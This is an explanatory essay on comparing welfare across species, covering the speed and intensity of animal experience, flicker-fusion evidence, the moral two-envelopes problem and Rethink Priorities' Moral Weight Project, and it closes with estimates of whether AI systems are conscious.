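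Behaviour and neurology offer further clues. The smallest land mammals react about 17 times as fast as the largest, and some flies startle within 5 milliseconds. Schukraft considers this evidence modest because many fast reactions are reflexes. A person pulls a hand from a hot stove, for example, before feeling any pain. He would prefer to compare conscious decisions, perhaps with a test of the "attentional blink", in which people often miss the second of two targets if it appears about 300 milliseconds after the first, but usually notice it at 100 or 700 milliseconds. Signals also travel between neurons faster when the neurons are closer together, and a grey parrot has roughly as many neurons as an owl monkey in a brain half the size.

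The third kind of evidence is how finely an animal's senses divide time. Songbirds' hearing divides time three to five times more finely than a human's. Honeybees can separate two smells that arrive 6 milliseconds apart, and fruit flies can separate smells 33 milliseconds apart. Zebra finches respond to details in calls that people can hear only in slowed-down recordings. Schukraft notes that a fluent speaker can follow rapid speech that a learner cannot, but nobody infers that time passes more slowly for the fluent speaker. He leaves open whether this comparison fits the birds.

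Schukraft estimated a roughly 70% chance that species differ significantly in how fast they experience time, meaning that some animals experience it at least twice as fast as some others for at least half their waking lives. He estimated that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per minute as humans, and doubted that any animal experiences time more than ten times faster or slower than humans do. Ranking animals by these estimates gives a very different order from ranking them by neuron count, and puts humans near the middle.

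### Flicker as a measure of experienced time

The best-studied measure of sensory speed is critical flicker-fusion frequency (CFF), the flicker rate above which a flashing light looks steady. It is the subject of Schukraft's second Rethink Priorities report on time, *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?*. Researchers can measure CFF by rewarding an animal with food when it correctly tells a flickering window from a steady one, and varying the flicker until it no longer can. They can also record the retina's electrical response to a flashing light. This method measures the fastest flicker the eye registers, which may be faster than the animal can see, and it often gives higher values than the behavioural method.

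Schukraft collected values for 70 species, ranging from about 7 to about 200 Hz. The table shows a selection, each divided by the human value.

| Animal | CFF (Hz) | Ratio to human |
|---|---|---|
| Leatherback sea turtle | 15 | 0.25 |
| Trout | 27 | 0.45 |
| Common cuttlefish | 42 | 0.7 |
| Human | 60 | 1 |
| Salmon | 72 | 1.2 |
| Domestic chicken | 87 | 1.45 |
| Ground squirrel | 120 | 2 |
| Pied flycatcher (a songbird) | 146 | 2.4 |
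| Honeybee | 200 | 3.3 |

About two-thirds of the species have lower CFF values than humans. This fits badly with the illustrative ranges in Muehlhauser's 2018 post, where he assumed that every animal he listed, including the trout, has a faster clock speed than a person. But CFF measures vision, so a low value is weak evidence about the clock speed of an animal that lives in the dark or relies on other senses.

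The case for CFF as a proxy for the speed of experience comes from evolution. Fine temporal resolution uses energy, so it should evolve only in animals that can use the extra information. If using that information requires conscious decisions, conscious processing probably has to be fast too. A ground squirrel that spots a predator, for example, must judge whether the predator has seen it, whether it can reach its burrow and which alarm call to give. A tsetse fly has an even higher CFF, at 145 Hz, but its behaviour is probably more rigid, so fast vision may only trigger its reflexes sooner. Schukraft therefore expects CFF to be informative, if at all, only for flexible animals that live in bright places and depend on sight.

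However, a person's flicker threshold falls in dim light, but the pitch they hear in a fly's buzz does not change, so at most an animal's maximum threshold could track its rate of experience. Eagleman and his colleagues dropped 20 people 31 metres in a controlled free fall and asked them to read digits on a rapidly flickering display. The participants judged their own falls to last 36% longer than other people's, but their ability to read the display did not improve. They knew they were safe, so perhaps their experience of time never changed. In another experiment, people preparing to reach for something saw flicker as slower, judged images to last longer and were better at detecting rapidly presented letters, which suggests that visual speed and experienced time sometimes change together.

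Herbst, Javadi and colleagues (2013), in *How Long Depends on How Fast*, tested the effect of flicker on perceived duration more directly. They fitted 30 people with goggles that flashed at rates from about 4 to 166 Hz. They first recorded the brain's response with scalp electrodes (EEG), then found the rate at which each person stopped seeing flicker, called the fusion threshold. Finally, participants compared lights of varying length with a two-second light at 166 Hz, which they all saw as steady. Two seconds of flicker at 4 Hz seemed to last as long as 2.7 seconds of steady light. The effect shrank as the flicker sped up and was absent above the fusion threshold, which averaged 49 Hz. However, the brain still responded in time with the flicker up to an average of 87 Hz.

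Flicker that the brain registered but the person did not see did not change how long the light seemed to last, which is a reason to be wary of CFF values taken from the retina. Increasing the number of visible flashes per second did not make the light seem to last longer either, although one might expect it to if experienced time depended simply on how many changes the senses take in. The experiment tested humans' judgments about short flashes of light, so it bears only indirectly on whether a flycatcher's life feels longer than a turtle's. But the participants' CFFs ranged from 31 to 82 Hz, so if experience sped up in proportion to CFF, one participant would have more than two and a half times as much experience per minute as another, which is hard to believe.

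Schukraft put the probability that CFF roughly tracks experienced time, even under ideal conditions, at about 40%. He gave a 45% chance that humans sometimes undergo real changes in their rate of experience. He thought characteristic differences between species were 90% likely if humans do undergo such changes, and 55% likely if they do not. The overall probability of species differences is therefore 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.71. He then gave a 55% chance that CFF tracks these differences if they exist, and 0.71 × 0.55 is about 0.39.

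An imaginary bird with a CFF of 120 Hz would have twice as much experience per minute as a human at 60 Hz if CFF tracks experience proportionally. If there is a 40% chance that it does, and the two rates are equal otherwise, the expected multiplier is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.4. Ten minutes of pain for the bird would then count as much as 14 minutes of equally intense human pain. Schukraft warned in his report for Rethink Priorities against putting CFF values into cost-effectiveness estimates this mechanically, because twice the CFF doesn't necessarily mean twice the rate of experience.

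### Mogensen's objection

The 70% figure is about whether rates differ. Schukraft thought that on any plausible theory of welfare, a faster rate makes a pain worse. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes this in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025). He accepts that pain is worse the longer it lasts, but argues that nobody has explained felt duration in a way that makes it matter for welfare when intensity and clock time are held fixed.

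One explanation, given by Arstila and Phillips, is that time seems slow when thoughts run fast compared with events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour recalled that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took only seconds. On this explanation, the student's mind was racing. Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts and memories move faster alongside it. They might make the pain more intense, but that is a difference in intensity, not in the speed of experience. He also doubts that there is a common unit for comparing the amount of thinking in very different minds.

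Another explanation is that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that an animal with more frames per second has more felt time. Some evidence for frames is that people watching a spinning disc in steady light can see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. But Mogensen argues that a mind without frames seems possible, and such a mind might have only one unbroken experience between two periods of unconsciousness. If how bad pain is depended only on the number of experiences, eight hours of pain would be no worse for this mind than one second.

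He considers whether gaps between frames could still support the idea. Suppose each moment of pain lasts *x* milliseconds and is followed by a gap of *y* milliseconds. A faster frame rate might shorten the gaps and fill more of each minute with pain, which would certainly be worse. But the sufferer would then be in pain for more objective time, so objective duration would still be what matters. Closing the gaps could also multiply the time in pain by at most 1 + *y*/*x*, which is a doubling if moments and gaps are equally long.

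Many people believe in felt duration because of a thought experiment. Suppose a computer could replay all of a woman's brain activity, and each replay were conscious. Her life would feel the same whether the replay took an hour or several decades, so it seems her welfare should be the same too. Mogensen replies that saying two lives feel the same requires matching the moments of one life with those of the other. Matching them by felt time would be circular. If any matching is allowed, then in a mind with no memory, a perfectly uniform one-second pain matches a two-second pain moment for moment, yet the two-second pain is plainly worse.

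*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends felt duration against this argument. It accepts that felt duration depends on the speed of thought and distinguishes two views of wellbeing. On the "container view", wellbeing is an impersonal quantity of value, and a longer stretch of clock time has room for more of it. On the "subject view", wellbeing has value only for someone, so what matters is how much of it happens to a given amount of subject, which depends on the speed of the mind. The subject view gives felt duration a role that Mogensen could not find for it, but only if the subject is separate from the experiences. The thesis acknowledges that if a person simply is a stream of feelings, speeding up the feelings speeds up the subject as well.

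Mogensen presents his argument as a challenge to defenders of felt duration and does not claim to have ruled out every theory of it. A funder who saw a 50% chance that felt duration matters would reduce the imaginary bird's multiplier from 1.4 to 1.2.

### How intensely animals can feel

Schukraft's fifth report, *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species* (Rethink Priorities), starts from the functions of pleasure and pain, which inform an animal about its condition, let it weigh hunger against danger, and teach it what to seek and avoid. He thinks this makes two extreme views unlikely. One is that insects have at most extremely faint feelings, which he doubts could motivate an animal to do anything. The other, which the writer Brian Tomasik has explored, is that a few active pain neurons might feel like the worst thing in the world to an animal with a tiny brain.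 Schukraft replies that an animal with only overwhelming experiences would make poor decisions.

Someone who thinks insect feelings are faint could say that weak pains are enough to motivate an insect if they are stronger than its other feelings. Schukraft answers that intense pain and strong motivation normally go together, and that anyone who thinks they don't in insects should give an evolutionary explanation. But this link is familiar mainly from humans, and part of the disagreement is about whether it holds in the same way for insects.

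Anticipation and understanding can worsen or ease pain, as Schukraft noted in his first report, and so can other mental abilities. People tend to judge pain as more severe if they think it is unjust, but in experiments, people who are better at ignoring irrelevant stimuli are less sensitive to pain. The philosopher Sahar Akhtar suggests that animals with a rudimentary sense of time may be worst off, because they can anticipate pain but cannot look forward to relief. Schukraft thinks many birds and mammals could fit this description.

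He is more confident that a richer emotional life widens the range. In one study, people with severe depression had lost about 80% of their wellbeing, nearly twice the loss associated with extreme pain. If other animals can become depressed, their worst experiences may be worse than those caused by physical pain alone. Researchers have found possible signs of depression even in fruit flies. After several days of vibrations they could not control, the flies consumed much less of a sweet reward, though their reflexes were normal.

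Schukraft says the idea that slow learners need stronger pain signals is speculative, because learning may depend more on how regularly a signal occurs than on how strong it is. He also suggests that an animal with twice the rate of experience might learn the same lesson from a pain half as intense. In that case the two effects would cancel out, and a funder who estimated speed and intensity separately and multiplied them could overstate the suffering of animals with faster rates of experience.

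Schukraft concluded that humans and other mammals probably have roughly similar intensity ranges, because the brain regions and chemistry involved in emotion are much alike across mammals. At least for pigs and cows, this counts against the low end of Muehlhauser's speculation, where intensity might fall dramatically in simpler brains. Schukraft thought it was unclear how birds, fish and invertebrates compare with mammals.

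There is no good objective measure for comparing how intensely different species feel. Mice urinate in a new place to mark territory, but in rats the same behavior is a sign of fear. Scientists can rate pain from the facial expressions of rabbits, horses and piglets, but they can't compare the ratings across species. They can also measure how much food an animal will give up, or how hard it will work, to avoid something. This ranks the animal's own preferences but doesn't show how strong its feelings are compared with another species'. When Schukraft wrote for Rethink Priorities, one of the most promising signs was gamma-band activity, a fast brain rhythm that varies with reported pain in people and apparent pain in mice and rats. Nobody had yet used it to compare the intensity of pain between species.

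### The acuity problem

Without a direct measure, researchers often reason from the complexity of an animal's choices. In 2024, Schukraft and his colleagues wrote that intensity should scale with "something like the complexity of valence-informing choices that organisms face". *The acuity problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from 10 August 2026, challenges this inference. It distinguishes an animal's range, meaning how intense its feelings can get, from its acuity, meaning how many levels of feeling it can tell apart. Loïc, an imaginary man, can feel slight discomfort and unbearable agony but nothing in between, so he has a wide range and low acuity. The welfare researchers Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim also treat the two as separate dimensions, which gives four possible profiles. An ant might have only a few levels of feeling, all of them mild, or it might resemble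 Loïc, or it might make many fine distinctions without ever feeling anything severe.

Suppose an ant has two levels of pain, with mild hunger and the fear of drowning at level 1 and starvation at level 2. When the ant is slightly hungry and sees a leaf floating on a puddle, it may risk drowning for a small meal. Evolution could correct this by moving the fear of drowning to a new level 1.5, or by moving it to level 2 and starvation to a new level 3. Either change lets the ant choose better, but only the second makes its worst pain worse. Complex choices are therefore direct evidence of acuity but only indirect evidence of range.

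Alonso and Schuck-Paim give reasons to expect some connection between acuity and range: needlessly severe pain would distract a simple animal from other dangers and might require a more demanding biology. *The acuity problem* counters that a starving animal may benefit from ignoring everything else, and that nobody knows whether severe feelings use more energy than subtle ones. Even if range increases with acuity, it could do so proportionally, logarithmically or exponentially, and these would give very different estimates. The post uses an example from Clatterbuck (2025). Under that example's assumptions, a funder maximizing expected value should help farmed insects before chickens if a chicken's welfare range is less than about 8.5 times an insect's, and chickens first if it is more. Counting the levels of feeling that each animal can distinguish would not show whether the ratio is above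 or below 8.5.

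## Combining the estimates and applying them to animals and AI

A funder has to combine the probability that an animal is conscious with an estimate of how much its experience counts. Muehlhauser gave a formula for this in *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight*. The formula multiplies the probability that members of a species are moral patients by their moral weight, the number of individuals affected, the average number of minutes of conscious experience affected per individual, and the average size of the benefit during those minutes. He called this naive and warned that it doesn't work because of a difficulty with averages known as the two-envelope problem.

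### Muehlhauser's ranges

Muehlhauser gave each moral weight a range that he meant to have an 80% chance of containing the right value. The ranges illustrate what someone might conclude if they cared most about the speed and intensity of experience and very little about self-awareness or reflection, but he did not endorse them. He said he wouldn't be surprised to learn that, on reflection, he would give pigs more weight than humans, or only 0.0001 times as much. Schukraft still thought the ranges were the best justified figures available in 2020.

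The table also gives two midpoints for each range. The arithmetic midpoint is halfway between the two ends. The geometric midpoint is the square root of their product, so you multiply by the same number to get from the low end to the midpoint as from the midpoint to the high end.

| Animal | Muehlhauser's 80% range (human = 1) | Geometric midpoint | Arithmetic midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 0.001–2 | 0.045 | 1.0 |
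| Pig | 0.0005–3.5 | 0.042 | 1.75 |
| Cow | 0.0001–5 | 0.022 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 0.00005–10 | 0.022 | 5.0 |
| Rainbow trout | 0.00001–13 | 0.011 | 6.5 |
| Fruit fly | 0.000001–20 | 0.0045 | 10 |

The geometric and arithmetic midpoints rank the animals in nearly opposite orders. They also lead to different choices in Muehlhauser's example of a funder who can help 10,000 trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 people. The figures here assume that every individual gets the same benefit for the same length of time. Muehlhauser did not rate pigs, so the figures use the 80% probability of patienthood that he gave cows. With geometric midpoints, the trout count as much as 80 people and the pigs as much as 33, so the funder should help the people. With arithmetic midpoints, the trout count as much as 45,500 people and the pigs as much as 1,400, so the funder should help the trout.

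Expected-value calculations use the mean of the whole distribution, but Muehlhauser did not say what shape the distribution has between and beyond the two ends. For a chicken with an 80% probability of patienthood, the geometric midpoint gives an expected weight of about 0.018. The mean is about 2.4 if the distribution is log-uniform (every tenfold step is equally likely), 4 if it is normal, and 1,500 if it is lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). These means come from an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one participant suspected that a chicken weight above two was an artefact of the distribution. The person who had calculated that weight replied that the obvious alternative distributions gave even higher figures.

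That reply is correct, but it doesn't make the figures more credible. A normal distribution with this range implies about a 10% chance that a chicken's moral weight is below zero, which makes no sense. The log-uniform distribution extends to about 46, and weights above 10 contribute nearly four-fifths of its mean. A funder who relied on that mean would be relying mostly on values outside the range Muehlhauser gave.

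### The two-envelope problem

Even a funder who was sure of the distribution would have to choose a unit. If a chicken is equally likely to count 0.01 as much as a human or exactly as much, its expected weight in human units is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.505. On the same odds, a human is equally likely to count as much as 100 chickens or as much as one, which averages 50.5. In chicken units, a chicken is therefore worth 1/50.5 of a human, or about 0.02. Given a choice between sparing ten chickens and sparing one human the same injury, the funder would spare the chickens using the first calculation and the human using the second.

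The moral two envelopes problem is named after a puzzle about money. One envelope contains twice as much as another, and you have picked one. The other seems equally likely to contain half or double the amount in yours, so it seems to be worth 1.25 times as much on average, which is a reason to switch. But after switching, the same argument would favor switching back. In *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, Derek Shiller (2024) explains one standard diagnosis, which is that the calculation adds up amounts in two different units. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, "the amount in my envelope" means $20 when switching loses and $10 when it gains.

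The fixed unit is harder to identify with moral weights. A funder who learns that a chicken counts 0.01 times as much as a human could conclude that chickens matter less than expected, or that humans matter more. Brian Tomasik described the moral version of the problem on his website, Reducing Suffering. He thinks it has no solution when people are uncertain between moral theories, because the theories have separate scales with no common unit.

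Michael St. Jules proposed an answer in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (2024), starting from an example by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that chickens count 1% as much as humans and a 50% chance that they don't count at all. In human units, a chicken is worth 0.005, so a grant that helps 300,000 chickens does more good than one that helps 1,000 people. In chicken units, a human is worth either 100 chickens or an astronomical number of them, so the grant that helps people always comes out ahead. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but saw no clear principle for choosing it.

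St. Jules argues that the value of human experience can stay fixed, because people know how bad their pain is from feeling it, and discoveries about its mechanism don't change that. For example, learning that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion does not make anyone's headache matter less. The uncertainty is about how far other animals have something like human experience, which is a factual question. St. Jules finds the same reasoning in Muehlhauser's story about his ankle. When the pain came, Muehlhauser hoped that nothing like it happened to fish, so he was using his own pain as the standard. The value of a chicken's experience would also make a bad unit because it might turn out to be zero, and the calculation would then divide by zero.

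The problem can also arise within a single human life. If a pleasure is equally likely to matter half as much or twice as much as a satisfied preference, each is worth 1.25 of the other on average. St. Jules suggests doing the calculation separately for each human reference point. A funder could then combine the results with a method that needs no common unit, such as a "moral parliament" in which delegates represent the competing views.

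*Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that many people do not think a human life has the same value on every moral theory. If chickens count for little because rational agency matters most, a human life might be worth far more than a hedonist thinks. Holding its value at 1 under every theory excludes that possibility. The post recommends writing out the results under each credible theory instead of focusing on those that favour animals.

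Another objection involves an alien who reasons about humans as St. Jules reasons about chickens. The alien, using its own welfare as the unit, could conclude that humans count for more than aliens, while humans conclude that aliens count for more. St. Jules accepts that his method could produce disagreements nobody can resolve, but he thinks they are no worse than other moral disagreements.

Using humans as the unit is easiest to defend for someone who has decided what matters and is unsure only which animals have it. That approach fits Schukraft's view that there is a fact about what an animal feels. It fits Muehlhauser's view less well, because his weights are forecasts of his own values and he expects consciousness to have fuzzy boundaries, so he is partly uncertain about what to value. Shiller concedes that if there is no fact about how it feels to be a chicken, only a choice about how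 to classify its states, the idea of measuring its capacity for welfare is in doubt.

### Grants for fish

The 2017 report affected funding before these questions were settled. Muehlhauser lists the decision to look into fish welfare grants among the investigation's main results. He had found no clear gap between chickens and fish in the probability of consciousness, and he noted that people kill far more fish than chickens and that some ways of helping fish seemed fairly cheap.

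He warned that the decision could be unwise, because the moral weight of fish might be too low to justify helping them, even if helping chickens was justified. Open Philanthropy went ahead partly because it had a policy of spreading its money across different views of what matters, which it called worldview diversification. Muehlhauser's 2018 figures for the two animals are not far apart. At the geometric midpoints, and after allowing for the probability of patienthood, a trout counts 0.008 and a chicken 0.018.

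### The Moral Weight Project

Muehlhauser also helped to fund the research that followed Schukraft's. He and Lewis Bollard, who ran the farm animal welfare programme, investigated two grants totalling $315,500 from Open Philanthropy to Rethink Priorities for work on moral patienthood and moral weight. Open Philanthropy hoped the results would help it compare farm animal projects with each other and with other causes. Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities — Moral Patienthood and Moral Weight Research* (2021) dates the award to March 2021. The philosopher Bob Fischer led the Moral Weight Project from May 2021 to October 2022.

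Schukraft also influenced the project. A co-CEO of Rethink Priorities wrote in a review that Schukraft's *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* had started a research programme there. In Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, which reports the project's results, Fischer uses Schukraft's probabilities directly and thanks him for his help. The project's method also resembles the atomistic approach Schukraft had outlined.

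Schukraft had stayed neutral between theories, but the project assumed hedonism, so only the intensity of pleasure and pain mattered. It also assumed that equal amounts of welfare count equally, which made status-adjusted welfare unnecessary. It went back to the term "moral weight", which Schukraft had avoided, and covered 11 farmed species instead of his roughly 30 orders of animals.

Fischer's team estimated each species' welfare range relative to that of humans. A welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare a member of the species can have at a given time. The team reviewed the evidence on more than 90 traits related to complex thought, decision-making and emotional life. They used several models to turn the traits into ranges, then combined the models through repeated random simulations. They then adjusted for the speed of experience, using CFF values and Schukraft's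 70% and 40% probabilities. Finally, they adjusted for the probability of sentience, which they estimated by extending Rethink Priorities' invertebrate database. The table gives some of the results.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
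| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

The team's range for chickens spans a factor of about 430, compared with 200,000 for Muehlhauser's, even though his is only an 80% range and leaves out the uncertainty about consciousness. The team's range is narrower partly because they did not assume a difference between species unless they could cite evidence for it. The low end of Muehlhauser's range allowed for dramatic differences in intensity without such evidence.

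A median of 0.332 for chickens compares how good or bad life can be at a single moment, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. Comparing whole lives requires multiplying by lifespan. An animal with half the human range that lives for ten years has one-sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80 years. For most charities, though, the relevant question is how far a reform moves an animal within its range.

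Fischer illustrates this with hens moved out of cages. Suppose a chicken's range is 10% of a human's, and the move takes the average hen from halfway down the negative part of her range to a quarter of the way down. If both species' ranges extend equally far above and below zero, the average hen gains 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025 of a healthy human year, each year. Forty hens would gain as much in a year as one person gains from an extra year of healthy life. If the published median of 0.332 is used instead of 10%, it would take about twelve hens.

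The team found it implausible that bees have a wider range than salmon, but kept the ranking because they knew of no non-arbitrary way to correct it. They also suspected that carp and salmon score lower than pigs and chickens largely because scientists have studied the fish less.

The scores could be too low or too high. The team treated missing evidence as a reason to think a species differs more from humans, which lowers the scores of little-studied animals. But they recorded most traits as either present or absent, although many come in degrees. One example is reversal learning, the ability to stop a behaviour that used to bring a reward and switch to another. If it had ten levels and shrimp reached only the second, marking it "present" would make their score too high.

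Dropping hedonism could also change the results. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that the choice of theory probably changes the gap between humans and other animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories. A change of that size is small compared with Muehlhauser's ranges, but large enough to reverse many funding decisions.

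Fischer calls the figures placeholders, but people have treated them as more than that. In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, James Brobin (2026) calls the project the most comprehensive attempt so far to compare welfare between species, but thinks many effective altruists are too confident in its figures. Open Philanthropy gave a further $15,000 to make a book on the project free to read.

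### From AlphaGo to language models

The only AI system to which Muehlhauser assigned a probability of consciousness was the version of AlphaGo that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He put it under 5%, relying little on the reasoning he used for animals. AlphaGo has no common ancestor with humans, its artificial neurons resemble real ones only in a very abstract way, and it can only play Go. Unlike with an animal's brain, he could trace much of what the program does, and he saw nothing in it that looked like consciousness. He kept the probability above zero because many scholars hold views that seem to imply AlphaGo is conscious. He thought its moral weight might be negligible even if it is conscious.

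As a functionalist, Muehlhauser accepted that a program could in principle be conscious. He had begun working with a programmer on a simple one that might be conscious if someone completed and ran it, and he wanted to vary its design to see how his moral intuitions responded. He thought any behaviour could occur without consciousness, with the possible exception of human-style reports of experience by systems of realistic size. That exception has since become much less useful, because language models learn from human writing and can describe feelings fluently whether or not they have any.

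Schukraft built his framework for animals, and it is harder to apply to software. It ties capacity for welfare to a species' normal variation, but developers can redesign a program at any time, so it is unclear what would count as a program's normal variation.

Later work on AI has used methods similar to Muehlhauser's table of marker features. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues recommended that companies assess their systems for markers of consciousness and agency, and express the results as probabilities. They cautioned against relying on behaviour, which a system may have learned by imitation, and gave more weight to the system's internal structure. Researchers on animal sentience also commonly use markers, so the idea may not have come from Muehlhauser.

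When Rethink Priorities announced its plan to estimate the probability of AI consciousness, it said it wanted to apply what it had learned from its animal research in the Moral Weight Project. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that resulted. The model combines 13 "stances" on consciousness. Some are scientific theories, and others are looser views, such as that a system is probably conscious if it seems like a person. Muehlhauser had also considered several theories, but he weighed them by intuition.

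Each stance specifies which of 20 general features matter and how much, and 206 more observable indicators provide evidence about those features. Experts estimated how likely each system is to have each indicator, except that the team made the estimates for humans and for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The model starts every system at a probability of one in six and updates it separately under each stance. It then averages the results, giving more weight to stances that a small group of experts found plausible. ELIZA ended at 0.6%, and the table shows the results for the other three systems.

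| System | Weighted average | Lowest stance | Highest stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models of 2024 | 8% | 2% | 57% |
| Chickens | 49% | 20% | 82% |
| Humans | 85% | 60% | 96% |

Shiller and colleagues do not endorse these percentages, which depend heavily on the arbitrary starting point. They have more confidence in the direction and relative strength of the evidence. The evidence on language models was about 0.43 times as likely if the models are conscious as if they are not. For chickens, it was 4.6 times as likely. If the ratio for language models held from any starting point, someone who began with a 50% probability that they are conscious would end at about 30%.

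The language models did better than chickens on only two stances, those based on resemblance to a person and on complex cognition. They did worst on stances that emphasize biology. The model treats related indicators as independent, which risks counting the same evidence twice. It also leaves out everything people know from introspection, which is reflected in its human score of 85%. The language models it assessed, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are well behind the systems of late 2026. *The Economist* used the model with newer data and a revised calibration in August 2026.

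AI companies have begun to act before better estimates are available. According to *Digital minds in 2025*, Anthropic helped the research group Eleos AI carry out an external welfare assessment of an Anthropic model, and introduced a "bail button" for distressed behaviour. *The state of AI consciousness research* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ researchers who work on the subject.

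The Digital Consciousness Model estimates whether a system is conscious, but not how much its experiences would count. Shiller wrote in 2024 that he would not endorse simply extending the Moral Weight Project's method to non-biological systems, because the same behaviour may be weaker evidence in a being that is less like a human. Differences in the speed of experience could make errors in moral weight very large. If felt duration matters and a conscious program ran a thousand times faster than a human mind, then under Muehlhauser's approach each minute it ran would count a thousand times as much as a minute of human experience, other things being equal.
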